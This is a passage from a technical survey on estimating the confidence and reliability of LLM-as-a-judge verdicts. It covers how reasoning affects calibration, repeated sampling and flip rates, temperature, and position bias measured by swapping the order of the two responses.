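*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) avoided this problem by running the same judges with and without a brief explanation before the judgement. It measured the standard deviation of the token probabilities over the possible judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the explanation reduced the standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002 on RewardBench and from 0.114 to 0.012 on MT-Bench, a benchmark with human verdicts on chatbot answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.318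 to 0.215 on RewardBench and from 0.331 to 0.186 on MT-Bench. The standard deviation also fell in every test where the two judges gave scores instead of a preference.

These are token probabilities, and Wang and colleagues did not ask the judges to state their confidence, so a stated number could stay moderate while the verdict token's probability approaches 1. But their accuracy results suggest that reasoning does less harm to accuracy when a developer sees only text. When judges scored each response separately on RewardBench, removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points if the final score was a mean weighted by token probabilities, but by only 1.4 points if it was the single most likely score. Most of the harm came from losing the spread of probability across scores, which a text-only interface doesn't show.

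### Early commitment

A model can settle on a verdict at the start and generate reasons for it afterwards, instead of using the reasoning to reach the verdict. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* by cutting a model's reasoning short at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point, they had the model answer immediately several times and recorded how often its answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning. A gradual rise in agreement means the reasoning is contributing to the answer, whereas if agreement is already high at 0%, the model would have given the same answer without it.

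Gai and colleagues tested two 32-billion-parameter models on four sets of questions and had another model, o3-mini, look for logical flaws in the reasoning. On commonsense questions, reasoning with early commitment had 0.47 flaws per answer, compared with 0.17 when agreement rose gradually. On legal questions, the figures were 5.84 and 4.36. The differences were small on graduate-level science (2.78 and 2.50) and on long reasoning puzzles (1.14 and 1.05). The commonsense difference remained among correct answers, so wrong answers don't explain the whole pattern.

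The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. In one example, the question asked which idea a man would dislike. The model wrote that he would probably favour the "control model", which pointed away from that option, and then answered "manual". Its answer had been nearly fixed from the beginning, with at least 92% agreement at every point. A judge would make the equivalent error if its comparison favoured A but it then answered B. A developer can find such cases by giving another model the comparison without the letter and having it identify which response the comparison supports.

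Gai and colleagues studied models that answer questions, so it is unknown how often judges commit early. The same test would work on a judge whose reasoning is visible, but the results would be hard to interpret on easy pairs. A judge that immediately sees that one response is nonsense should show high agreement from the start, and its confidence would be justified. Early commitment is a warning sign mainly on pairs that should require reasoning, where a long, orderly comparison can make a snap verdict look carefully considered.

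### Accuracy with and without reasoning

None of this means that reasoning makes verdicts worse. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode off and on. In thinking mode, the models generate reasoning before the verdict. The researchers used the same prompts in both settings and showed each pair in both orders. The last row of the table is the plain average of the four categories.

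| Category | 0.6B parameters, off → on | 1.7B parameters, off → on | 4B parameters, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |
| Average | 51.9% → 62.0% | 67.6% → 77.9% | 79.1% → 89.7% |

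Each model gained about 10 percentage points on average, but the gain varied widely by category. All three gained around 20 points on reasoning, where a judge can find an error by working through the problem, and between 0 and 4 points on safety. On safety, a written list of criteria helped the two larger models much more than thinking did, and raised the largest model's accuracy to 95.3%.

Landesberg found a change in the opposite direction. In a test with 300 prompts, a judge that gave only a score selected the best response 39% of the time. When told to think step by step, it selected the best response 35% of the time and used an average of 287 tokens instead of 6. Landesberg gives no confidence interval, but if the two runs were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 4 points, so a gap of about 12 prompts could easily be chance. The result is better evidence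 that reasoning failed to help than that it did harm.

The judges in the two experiments also had different tasks. Landesberg's judge scored the responses one at a time, and the developer's program picked the response with the highest score, though ties were frequent. The candidates were several chatbot answers to everyday prompts, often similar in quality, while many RewardBench pairs contain an error that a careful reader can find. The Qwen models were also very small, and smaller judges may depend more on written steps.

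The results from Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. When judges scored responses and the researchers averaged the scores weighted by token probability, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. When judges chose directly between two responses, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's text verdicts on RewardBench from 58.9% to 68.9%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly on RewardBench, from 89.7% to 88.4%, and rose slightly on MT-Bench, from 85.6% to 86.3%. A developer who uses a small judge for direct comparisons therefore has good reason to expect reasoning to make its verdicts more accurate. A developer with a stronger judge would need to test it on similar pairs to find out whether reasoning helps.

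As the JudgeBench comparison suggested, a judge's ECE can fall because its verdicts become more accurate, even if its confidence is no better at identifying errors. Jayarao and colleagues did not measure stated confidence, so their results can't show whether thinking helped the judges recognise their errors.

Radharapu and colleagues measured the ECE of stated confidence in six judges that all reasoned first. It was between 7 and 21 points on checkable answers and between 12 and 20 on human preferences. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version fine-tuned for judging had almost identical errors, about 11 points on checkable answers and 19 on preferences, although their accuracy differed. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did reduce its error on checkable answers, from 13 points to 7.

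### Confidence in reasoning models

There is also substantial evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models, trained to generate long reasoning, with ordinary versions of the same underlying models. All had about 32 billion parameters. Each model solved a question, assessed its own confidence step by step and chose one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

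Greater accuracy can't explain all of this. On TriviaQA, GLM-4 and its reasoning version had nearly the same accuracy (81.4% and 82.4%), but the reasoning version had a lower ECE (0.029 versus 0.084) and a higher AUROC (0.777 versus 0.675). On another set of factual questions, the reasoning version was 7 points less accurate but still had better ECE and AUROC. The ordinary Qwen2.5 model placed more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the two highest confidence bands, while a reasoning model built from it used a wider range. So reasoning can improve the ranking of answers as well as lower average confidence.

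The paper's cleanest test of reasoning itself is Qwen3, which can run with thinking on or off. The paper reports a large improvement with thinking on, but this result needs caution. The published figures for Qwen3 with thinking are identical to those for a different model, QwQ, on every dataset and measure in the main tables. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

Yoon and colleagues also looked at which part of the reasoning helps. When they stopped the models at successive points, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, which did not happen in ordinary models. In one example, a model had the right answer, Cleisthenes, throughout, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and recovered when it rejected him. Removing such alternatives and reversals from the reasoning made calibration significantly worse. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained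 examples of such reasoning. Telling a model to reason explicitly about its own confidence helped only a little.

This is the closest evidence for the procedure in which the judge argues for each response in turn, because that procedure also makes the judge consider the alternative. The evidence is less encouraging for critiques prompted only by "How sure are you, and why?" Both inferences are uncertain because the experiments used questions with a single correct answer. A model may also benefit more from exploring an alternative when its own reasoning leads there than from arguing both sides on instruction.

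*VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese questions with images and text, asks models for their confidence in a second turn, after they have answered. GPT-4.1's stated confidence averaged 96.8%, with an ECE of 48.2 points. The reasoning model o3 averaged 56.7%, with an ECE of 17.7 points, and was the most accurate of the models tested. But the two models differ in much more than reasoning, and an ECE of nearly 18 points is still large.

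More reasoning can worsen calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every depth of reasoning, and found that deeper reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. Between the low and high settings, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts are in claims about climate and health. Longer reasoning budgets consistently increased overconfidence. The reasoning models reached 48.7% accuracy, while models that could search for evidence reached 89.3%.

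These findings are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, because adding reasoning to a model that had little is a different change from extending reasoning that was already long. The search result suggests why more reasoning might stop helping. A judge that doesn't know a fact, or doesn't know what a particular group of readers likes, can't learn it by writing more and can only elaborate its first guess. For a judge with an adjustable reasoning setting, a developer should therefore compare the calibration of several settings on labelled pairs before paying for the highest.

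### Showing the reasoning to another model

A developer who uses a separate model to rate a verdict must decide whether to show that model the first judge's reasoning. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) studied a similar situation in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. One model reasoned and answered a question, and another judged whether the answer was correct, with or without seeing that reasoning. Because the reasoning came from the model being evaluated, the experiment shows how a judge reacts to another model's reasoning but doesn't measure how a judge's own reasoning affects its confidence.

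Weak judges tended to accept more answers when they saw the reasoning. On a set of factual questions where only 23.2% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers with the reasoning, 18.8% instead of 43.0%, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But even strong judges accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model than the Qwen generators. A weak rater should therefore probably see the question, the two responses and the verdict, but not the argument for the verdict. Including the argument may help a strong rater, and a few hundred labelled pairs would be enough to detect a difference as large as Claude's.

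## Repeating the same question

A judge that reasons before answering might reach the opposite verdict if it reasoned again. A developer who sees only the judge's text can estimate how often this happens by sending the same prompt many times and counting the verdicts. This method doesn't require the judge to state its confidence. The count measures how repeatable the verdict is, not whether it is correct.

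### Counting the verdicts

The developer fixes the prompt, the order of the two responses, the model version and the settings, then makes n separate calls. If k of them choose A, the share k/n estimates P(A | x), the judge's overall probability of choosing A.

The calls have to be independent, so asking for ten verdicts in one reply doesn't work. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick random numbers and listed its earlier picks in the prompt. The model tended to jump away from its last pick. A service that answered identical requests from its cache would cause the opposite error, making the judge look more stable than it is. To prevent this, Ayyagari (2026) suggests in *Pinned and Still Unstable* adding a short meaningless string that changes with every call.

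Some replies may contain no readable verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had none because they reached the length limit first. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. If such replies are dropped, the estimate covers only the calls that finished.

Suppose ten calls on the train question give eight verdicts for A. The estimate is 0.80, but ten calls are few. The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), is about 0.25, which would put the upper limit at an impossible 1.05. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p for the observed share and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

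(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For eight out of ten, this gives an interval of 0.49 to 0.94, so the judge might choose A almost every time or only about half the time. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to 0.71 to 0.87. Ten identical verdicts out of ten put the lower limit at only 0.72. These intervals describe the judge's chance of choosing A under one prompt and one order, and they would be just as narrow if A were the wrong answer.

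Two other numbers summarise the same counts. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, so it is 0.20 for eight against two. Verdict entropy measures how widely the verdicts spread over all the outcomes:

H = −Σ p_v log₂ p_v, summed over the verdicts v

Entropy is 0 bits when every verdict is the same, 0.72 bits for eight against two and 1 bit for an even split between two outcomes. It adds information beyond the flip rate mainly when the judge can declare a tie. Six verdicts for A and four for B give a flip rate of 0.40 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. Six for A, two for B and two ties give the same flip rate but an entropy of 1.37 bits.

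A flip rate estimated from a few calls is too low on average, because chance makes one verdict look like the favourite. A judge that is evenly split has a true flip rate of 50%, but the average flip rate in samples of ten calls is 38%. For the same reason, the more common verdict's share of the calls overstates how strongly the judge leans towards it.

If a developer only needs a label, the majority verdict may be enough. The columns below show how often the majority verdict matches the judge's favoured response when the judge chooses that response in 60%, 70% or 80% of calls.

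| Calls | 60% preference | 70% preference | 80% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| 11 | 75% | 92% | 99% |
| 21 | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 51 | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a model prefers one response 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 calls picks that response only about 75% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 calls, or about 1,700 if the preference is 52%. When the preference is that weak, it is better to record a tie than to pay for enough calls to pick a winner.

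### Temperature and other sources of variation

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before converting the logits into probabilities, so a low T favours the likeliest token and a high T flattens the differences. For a judge that answers with a single letter, the effect on the verdict is easy to calculate:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d/T))

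Here d is the difference between the logits for A and B. In the earlier logprob example, d was 0.60, so the judge would choose A 65% of the time at a temperature of 1. With the same pair, it would choose A 57% of the time at a temperature of 2, 77% at 0.5, 95% at 0.2 and always at 0. The evidence about the responses is the same at every temperature, so k/n can't be treated as the chance that A is better unless someone has checked it at the temperature in use.

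Changing the temperature T doesn't change which of two pairs has the larger d, so in principle it preserves the ranking of single-letter verdicts by confidence. But with ten calls per pair, a low temperature makes most pairs unanimous, so they tie in the ranking. A temperature of 1 is arguably the most natural choice because it samples from the model's own distribution, but that distribution may not be calibrated.

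If the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, however, lowering the temperature doesn't always move k/n towards the majority. Temperature then affects every token of the comparison, and one early word can change the rest of the argument. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, so it produces a single passage. That passage can end in a different verdict from most sampled passages.

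Verdicts can vary even at a temperature of 0, where sampling should play no part. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can change with the other requests a server is processing. Some models also send each token through only part of the network, and other users' requests can affect which part. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in their logits can change which one is chosen, and with it the reasoning that follows. Ayyagari treats these as likely causes but did not test them.

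None of these sources of variation makes the judge choose A in proportion to its confidence that A is better. A judge that estimated a 60% chance that readers prefer A, and then followed its instructions to name the better response, would answer A every time. Telling it to vary its answers wouldn't help much. Gu and colleagues told models to choose one of four servers with equal probability and repeated the request 1,024 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one server 70% of the time and two others almost never. In similar tests with random numbers, changing the temperature did not correct the bias. A 60% share of repeated verdicts is therefore a different quantity from an elicited probability of 0.6, even from the same judge.

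### Interfaces that fix the temperature

Many current commercial models no longer let developers choose the temperature. Google previously advised developers, in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, to leave it at 1.0 because lower values could cause looping or worse reasoning. According to TechDevNotes (2026), which tracks changes to Google's documentation, Google deprecated temperature on July 21, 2026, along with top-p and top-k, which restrict sampling to the more likely tokens. Google now tells developers to remove all three settings from requests to its latest Flash models.

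According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the service ignores the temperature in requests that still include one. Because these requests don't fail, a researcher can set the temperature to 0 and unknowingly report results at a temperature that the service never applied. Gemini 3.7 Flash also rejects the parameter that requests several replies at once, so each repeat needs its own call.

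Anthropic's limits on sampling parameters produce an error instead. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Fable 5 keeps the limits of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes an interface that largely matches Fable 5's, with thinking always on. LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many providers' models, states directly that Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default.

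The evidence for OpenAI's models is less official. APIYI, which resells model access, found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra rejects the temperature parameter. An error message in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that GPT-5 nano accepted only the default temperature of 1. A developer in another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that more of the reasoning models now accept a temperature when reasoning effort is "none". Some OpenAI models also return logprobs at that setting, and a developer who can get those has little reason to sample a single-letter verdict repeatedly.

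On models with a fixed temperature, repeated calls still work, but the provider determines how much the verdicts vary. A new model version can change k/n without any change in accuracy. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can set the temperature themselves.

### Fifty verdicts on each of 29 tasks

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured flip rates with far more repeats than most studies use. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared a response from GPT-4o-mini with one from GPT-4o 50 times per task, at a temperature of 1. The 29 tasks covered ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics.

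The mean flip rate was 13.6%, with the two judges at 13.3% and 13.9%. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because most of the instability came from a minority of tasks. Each judge had eight tasks with a flip rate above 20%. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten. The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so a dataset with more obvious winners would probably have a lower flip rate.

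The highest flip rate was 56%, on a reasoning task with GPT-4.1-mini. The judge could declare a tie, so there were three possible verdicts. At a flip rate of 56%, the most common verdict appeared 22 times in 50, and each of the other two appeared at least six times. Yagubyan calls this worse than a fair coin, but a flip rate can't exceed 50% when there are only two outcomes.

Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 verdicts and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One verdict matched 86.6% of the time, about three were enough for 90%, and 11 were needed for 95%. These figures are averages over all the tasks, while the 75% for 11 calls in the table above applies to a judge with a 60% preference. On the 15 tasks with flip rates of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts and reaching 95% took more than 50.

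The majority of 50 calls is uncertain on close pairs. If the judge's true preference for one answer is 60%, 50 calls produce a majority for that answer about 90% of the time and a tie in another 4% of cases. More importantly, the study measures verdicts against the judge's own majority. Yagubyan describes the minority verdicts as incorrect, but the study had no human labels or verified answers to compare them with.

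The order of the responses also varied at random between calls. A judge that always chose the first response would never change its verdict if the order were fixed, but with random ordering it would choose each response about half the time, giving a flip rate near 50%. The 13.6% may therefore combine random variation with position bias. Yagubyan uses "A" both for GPT-4o-mini's response and for the response in first position, so readers cannot separate the two effects using the published totals. Keeping the order fixed would isolate the random variation, while using each order equally often and recording the counts separately would measure both effects.

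The same problem affects the test at a temperature of 0, which used ten verdicts per task. The mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and one of GPT-4.1-mini's tasks still had a rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to variation on the servers. But if the order was random here too, as the description suggests, complete position bias would also produce the 50% rate on that task.

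### Verdicts that change at temperature 0

Ayyagari kept the order fixed within each set of repeats, so position bias cannot explain the flips. The first pilot used 50 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite ten times per prompt at a temperature of 0. All ten verdicts agreed on 80% of the prompts, and the mean flip rate was 6.4%.

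Ayyagari defines the flip rate differently from Yagubyan, as the share of all possible pairs of runs that disagree. If eight verdicts go one way and two the other, 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, which gives a flip rate of 36%, compared with 20% by Yagubyan's definition. The pilot's 6.4% would be roughly 4% by Yagubyan's definition.

The full study had four judges compare responses from ten models with a fixed reference response, again ten times each. Arena-Hard supplied 5,000 comparisons and AlpacaEval 2 supplied 8,050. The table shows the share of pairs of runs that disagreed.

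| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 was about 40 times as unstable as Haiku 4.5, although both ran on the same cloud platform. One judge's flip rate therefore can't be used to predict another's, even within a model family. The study didn't compare the verdicts with human judgements, so Haiku's consistency isn't evidence that its verdicts are better. The true flip rates might be somewhat higher, because Ayyagari did nothing to prevent the service from reusing saved replies.

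At a temperature of 0, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Only about a quarter of those had a single dissenting verdict, and half were split 7 to 3 or closer. Most pairs therefore get the same verdict every time, but a minority are seriously divided, and a developer can't tell from one call which kind of pair the model has judged.

The variation mattered much less for totals, because the flips on hundreds of prompts mostly cancelled out. No judge changed any model's overall win or loss against the reference between runs. Sonnet 4.5's top three models on Arena-Hard still differed in at least half of the run pairs. One verdict per prompt is often enough to rank clearly different models, but a developer who trains on individual labels can't rely on errors cancelling within a single response pair.

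### Changing the prompt between calls

Repeated calls with an identical prompt can't show whether the verdict depends on the wording. A developer can instead write several prompts that ask for the same thing and divide the calls among them. If the verdict changes with the wording, it depends on a choice that should be irrelevant. The wordings have to be equivalent, since replacing "better" with "more accurate" would change the question.

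The counts for each wording should stay separate. If a judge picks A nine times out of ten under one wording and three times out of ten under another, its combined share for A is 60%. A judge that picks A six times out of ten under both wordings has the same combined share. More calls would settle the second judge's preference, but the first judge's preference depends on the wording, so the developer has to decide which prompt expresses the intended standard.

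Yagubyan tested a second wording on ten tasks, with 20 verdicts per judge and wording. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and task. Some of those changes may have been due to chance. If a judge prefers one response 60% of the time, two batches of 20 calls using the same prompt would have opposite majorities about 19% of the time. A fair test would compare how often the majority changes between wordings with how often it changes between repeated batches of one wording.

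Simulated Annotators, Jung and colleagues' method, varies the prompt to simulate different people's preferences. The developer collects a few preference judgements from each of several people and puts one person's choices into each prompt as examples. The judge uses those examples to predict a preference for the new pair. For the train question, one prompt might show choices by someone who likes full explanations, and another by someone who checks the facts first.

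With N annotators, and E_j for the examples from annotator j, the confidence is the highest average probability given to any verdict y:

c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σ P(y | x, E_j)

Jung and colleagues usually used five annotators with five examples each. Their method reads each annotator's probabilities from the tokens, so a text-only version has to count verdicts instead. With one verdict per annotator and no ties, the confidence can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. Calling each annotator several times would give finer values and separate disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within one annotator.

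Disagreement is supposed to mean that people with different tastes would choose differently, and there is some evidence that it does. When Jung and colleagues used the method to set aside uncertain pairs from Chatbot Arena, an average of 81.5% of people chose the majority response on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the pairs they kept. But examples with random labels also produced most of the improvement in calibration over token probabilities. Much of the useful variation may therefore come from changing the prompt, and less of it from imitating real people.

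Many datasets have only one label per pair and no record of individual tastes. For these, Jung and colleagues gave each simulated annotator a different set of pairs with the ordinary labels, which worked nearly as well. At a target of 85% agreement with people, going from one annotator to five raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2% and more than quadrupled the cost of calls. Repeats are worth more in a text-only version than this comparison suggests, because a single annotator then gives only a letter instead of the graded score that a token probability provides.

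### Stopping early on clear cases

Most pairs are stable and a few are very unstable, so giving every pair the same number of calls is wasteful. Yagubyan recommends screening all pairs with 5 to 10 calls, then using 20 to 50 on those that look unclear, but did not test this.

The simplest rule is to stop once the remaining calls can't change the majority verdict. With a maximum of 11 calls and no ties allowed, the developer can stop as soon as one response has six votes. A judge that always gives the same verdict needs six calls, and one that picks each response half the time needs 9.3 on average.

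A riskier rule is to stop after five identical verdicts and otherwise continue to 20. Yagubyan's 14 stable tasks had a mean flip rate of 2.9%, and the other 15 averaged 23.6%. If every task had its group's mean rate, this rule would use about 12 calls per task instead of 20. But an evenly split judge gives five identical verdicts 6.25% of the time, so the rule would wrongly treat about 625 of 10,000 such pairs as clear.

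The developer should choose the checkpoints in advance, because checking after every call and stopping at the first convincing result makes it more likely that such a result will occur by chance. If the calls for a pair stop at five out of five, the pair still shouldn't receive a confidence of 100%, since the Wilson interval for that result starts at 57%. The stopping rule also can't detect an error that the judge repeats every time.

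## Swapping the order of the two responses

Repeated calls in a fixed order can't reveal position bias. To detect it, a developer can swap the two responses, send the pair again, and check whether the judge still picks the same response. This test needs only the text of the two verdicts.

### Two calls and their outcomes

Prompts usually label the responses by position, so the correct answer to the train question is "A" in one call and "B" in the other. A program has to translate each letter back into the response it refers to before comparing the verdicts. The same letter twice means that the judge changed its choice. If A and B are instead fixed names for the two responses, wherever they appear, the possible outcomes are:

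| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Agreement on A |
| B | B | Agreement on B |
| A | B | First position chosen twice |
| B | A | Second position chosen twice |
| Tie | Tie | Agreement on a tie |
| Tie | A or B | Partial disagreement |
| A or B | Tie | Partial disagreement |

Researchers call a preference for the first position primacy bias and a preference for the second recency bias.

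Zheng and colleagues (2023) used the test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They counted a win only if the judge chose the same response in both orders, and treated contradictory verdicts as a tie. This rule protects a ranking from position bias, but it gives the same label to pairs the judge rates as equal and pairs where its verdict depended on the order.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, used disagreement between the two orders as a measure of uncertainty about each item. They collected several verdicts in each order, computed the entropy of all the wins, ties and losses together, and sent the items with the highest entropy to human annotators.

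### What agreement means in a simple model

A simple model helps to explain what the test measures. It is an illustration, and real judges may not follow it. Let d be the strength of the judge's preference for A over B and b the pull of the first position, both in log-odds:

log-odds of choosing A when A comes first = d + b

log-odds of choosing A when A comes second = d − b

Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added an order term of this kind to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Davidson and Beaver's version, with an extra term for ties, to analyse judgements about advertisements in chatbot answers.

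A deterministic judge chooses A whenever the log-odds are positive. It picks the same response in both orders only if d + b and d − b have the same sign, which requires |d| > |b|. With d = 0.5 and b = 1, the log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, so the judge picks the first position twice. With d = 2 and the same bias, the log-odds are 3 and 1, so it picks A twice.

If a deterministic judge has no position bias, b is 0 and it passes the test on every pair, whether its preference d is 5 or 0.01, so a pass can't be used to estimate its confidence in any single pair. A pass is informative only when bias could have prevented it. If b is 1, for example, a pass shows that the judge's preference is stronger than 1. Removing a deterministic judge's position bias therefore improves its verdicts but makes the swap test useless for estimating confidence.

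When the judge's verdicts are sampled independently, agreement is informative even without bias. The odds that an agreement is on A rather than B are the product of the odds in the two orders:

P(A twice) / P(B twice) = e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

The position bias cancels among pairs of verdicts that agree. With d = 0.5 and b = 1, the judge chooses A with probability 0.82 when A comes first and 0.38 when A comes second. It chooses A in both orders 31% of the time and B in both orders 11% of the time. The verdicts therefore agree 42% of the time, and 73% of those agreements are on A. Without position bias, a single call would choose A only 62% of the time.

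The disagreements can be used to estimate b. The judge picks the first position both times in 51% of cases and the second position both times in 7%. The odds of the first outcome against the second are e^(2b), because d cancels. The table below shows how d and b affect the results.

| Preference d | Bias b | Chance of agreement | Share of agreements on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 53% | 73% |
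| 0.5 | 1 | 42% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 79% | 98% |
| 2 | 1 | 71% | 98% |

More bias makes agreement rarer without making it less trustworthy. But a judge that guesses at random also agrees with itself half the time, so one agreement is weak evidence of a strong preference. Writing p₁ for the probability of choosing A when A comes first and p₂ for the probability when it comes second, the chance of agreement without ties is:

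½ + 2(p₁ − ½)(p₂ − ½)

The probability of agreement falls below one half only if p₁ and p₂ lie on opposite sides of 0.5, so that the judge's preferred response changes with the order. Random variation alone can push the agreement rate below 50% in a small sample, but a rate below 50% over many pairs is a sign of position bias.

Here d is the judge's own preference, so agreement between the two orders makes it more likely that the label matches that preference, not that the label is correct.

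### When the bias is not a constant shift

The cancellation requires only that, for each pair, moving A from first to second place changes the log-odds from d + b to d − b, so b can vary between pairs. If it does, a developer can't measure a judge's bias once and subtract it from every verdict.

There is good evidence that b varies. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, ran three unnamed models on five datasets, with up to 12 calls in each order for every pair. On one set of chatbot preferences, the first model gave the same verdict in every call on 37% of pairs, favoured the first position on 30% and favoured the second on 33%. Its average bias would be close to zero, although the order affected its verdicts on most pairs. Other combinations of model and dataset were one-sided. On a set about Python code, the third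 model favoured the first position on 65% of pairs and the second on only 4%.

The cancellation fails if position bias works differently. For example, a judge might pick the first response regardless of content in 40% of calls and choose A in 62% of the rest. It would then choose A with probability 0.77 when A comes first and 0.37 when A comes second, almost the same as in the example above. But only 67% of its agreements would be on A, rather than 73%, because the calls that ignore content weaken the preference in both orders.

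The order can also change how the judge reads the responses. If A explains why a common mistake is wrong and B makes that mistake, the judge may notice the error more easily when it reads A first. The preference d then differs between the orders, so a single number can't describe it. Judges that write a comparison before their verdict seem especially likely to show this effect, because the order can affect which response they discuss first and everything they write after that.

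### Balanced repeats and averaged probabilities

One verdict per order gives only a rough idea of p₁ and p₂. Order-balanced sampling calls the judge n times in each order. If the judge chooses A in k₁ of the calls with A first and k₂ of the calls with A second, then k₁/n estimates p₁ and k₂/n estimates p₂.

Choosing the order at random for each call is not an adequate substitute for using each order equally often. With ten calls, there is an 11% chance that at least eight use the same order. A judge that always picks the first position would then seem to prefer one response by at least eight votes to two. With five calls in each order, the same judge would give each response five votes.

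The averaged counts can stand in for a measure that normally requires token probabilities. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, define Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE) using one call in each order. They read the judge's probability of choosing A from the verdict token in both calls, and average the two:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

BPE = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

BPE is 0 when the judge is certain of the same response in both orders, and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when p̄ is 0.5. For measures that need a confidence score, Badshah and colleagues use the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄. This score and the entropy give the same ranking of pairs from most to least certain, so a developer who only wants to find the doubtful labels doesn't need to compute the entropy.

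BPE needs the model's probabilities, and Badshah and colleagues leave its adaptation to text-only interfaces to future work. The obvious approximation replaces the token probabilities with counts:

p̄ ≈ (k₁ + k₂) / 2n

Suppose ten calls in each order give A eight votes when it comes first and four when it comes second. Then p̄ is 0.60 and the entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum. The standard error of p̄ is 0.10, so even 20 calls leave a 95% range of roughly 0.40 to 0.80. With one call per order, p̄ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, which is the ordinary swap test. Badshah and colleagues found that averaged token probabilities ranked verdicts better than the swap test in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

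If the judge replies with a single letter at a temperature of 1, the counts approach the averaged token probabilities as n grows. At other temperatures, or if the judge reasons first, they approach a different value. The same is true of repeats in a single order. Wang and colleagues' 2023 entropy measure is a precedent for using counts from both orders, but the results of this approximation may not match those of BPE.

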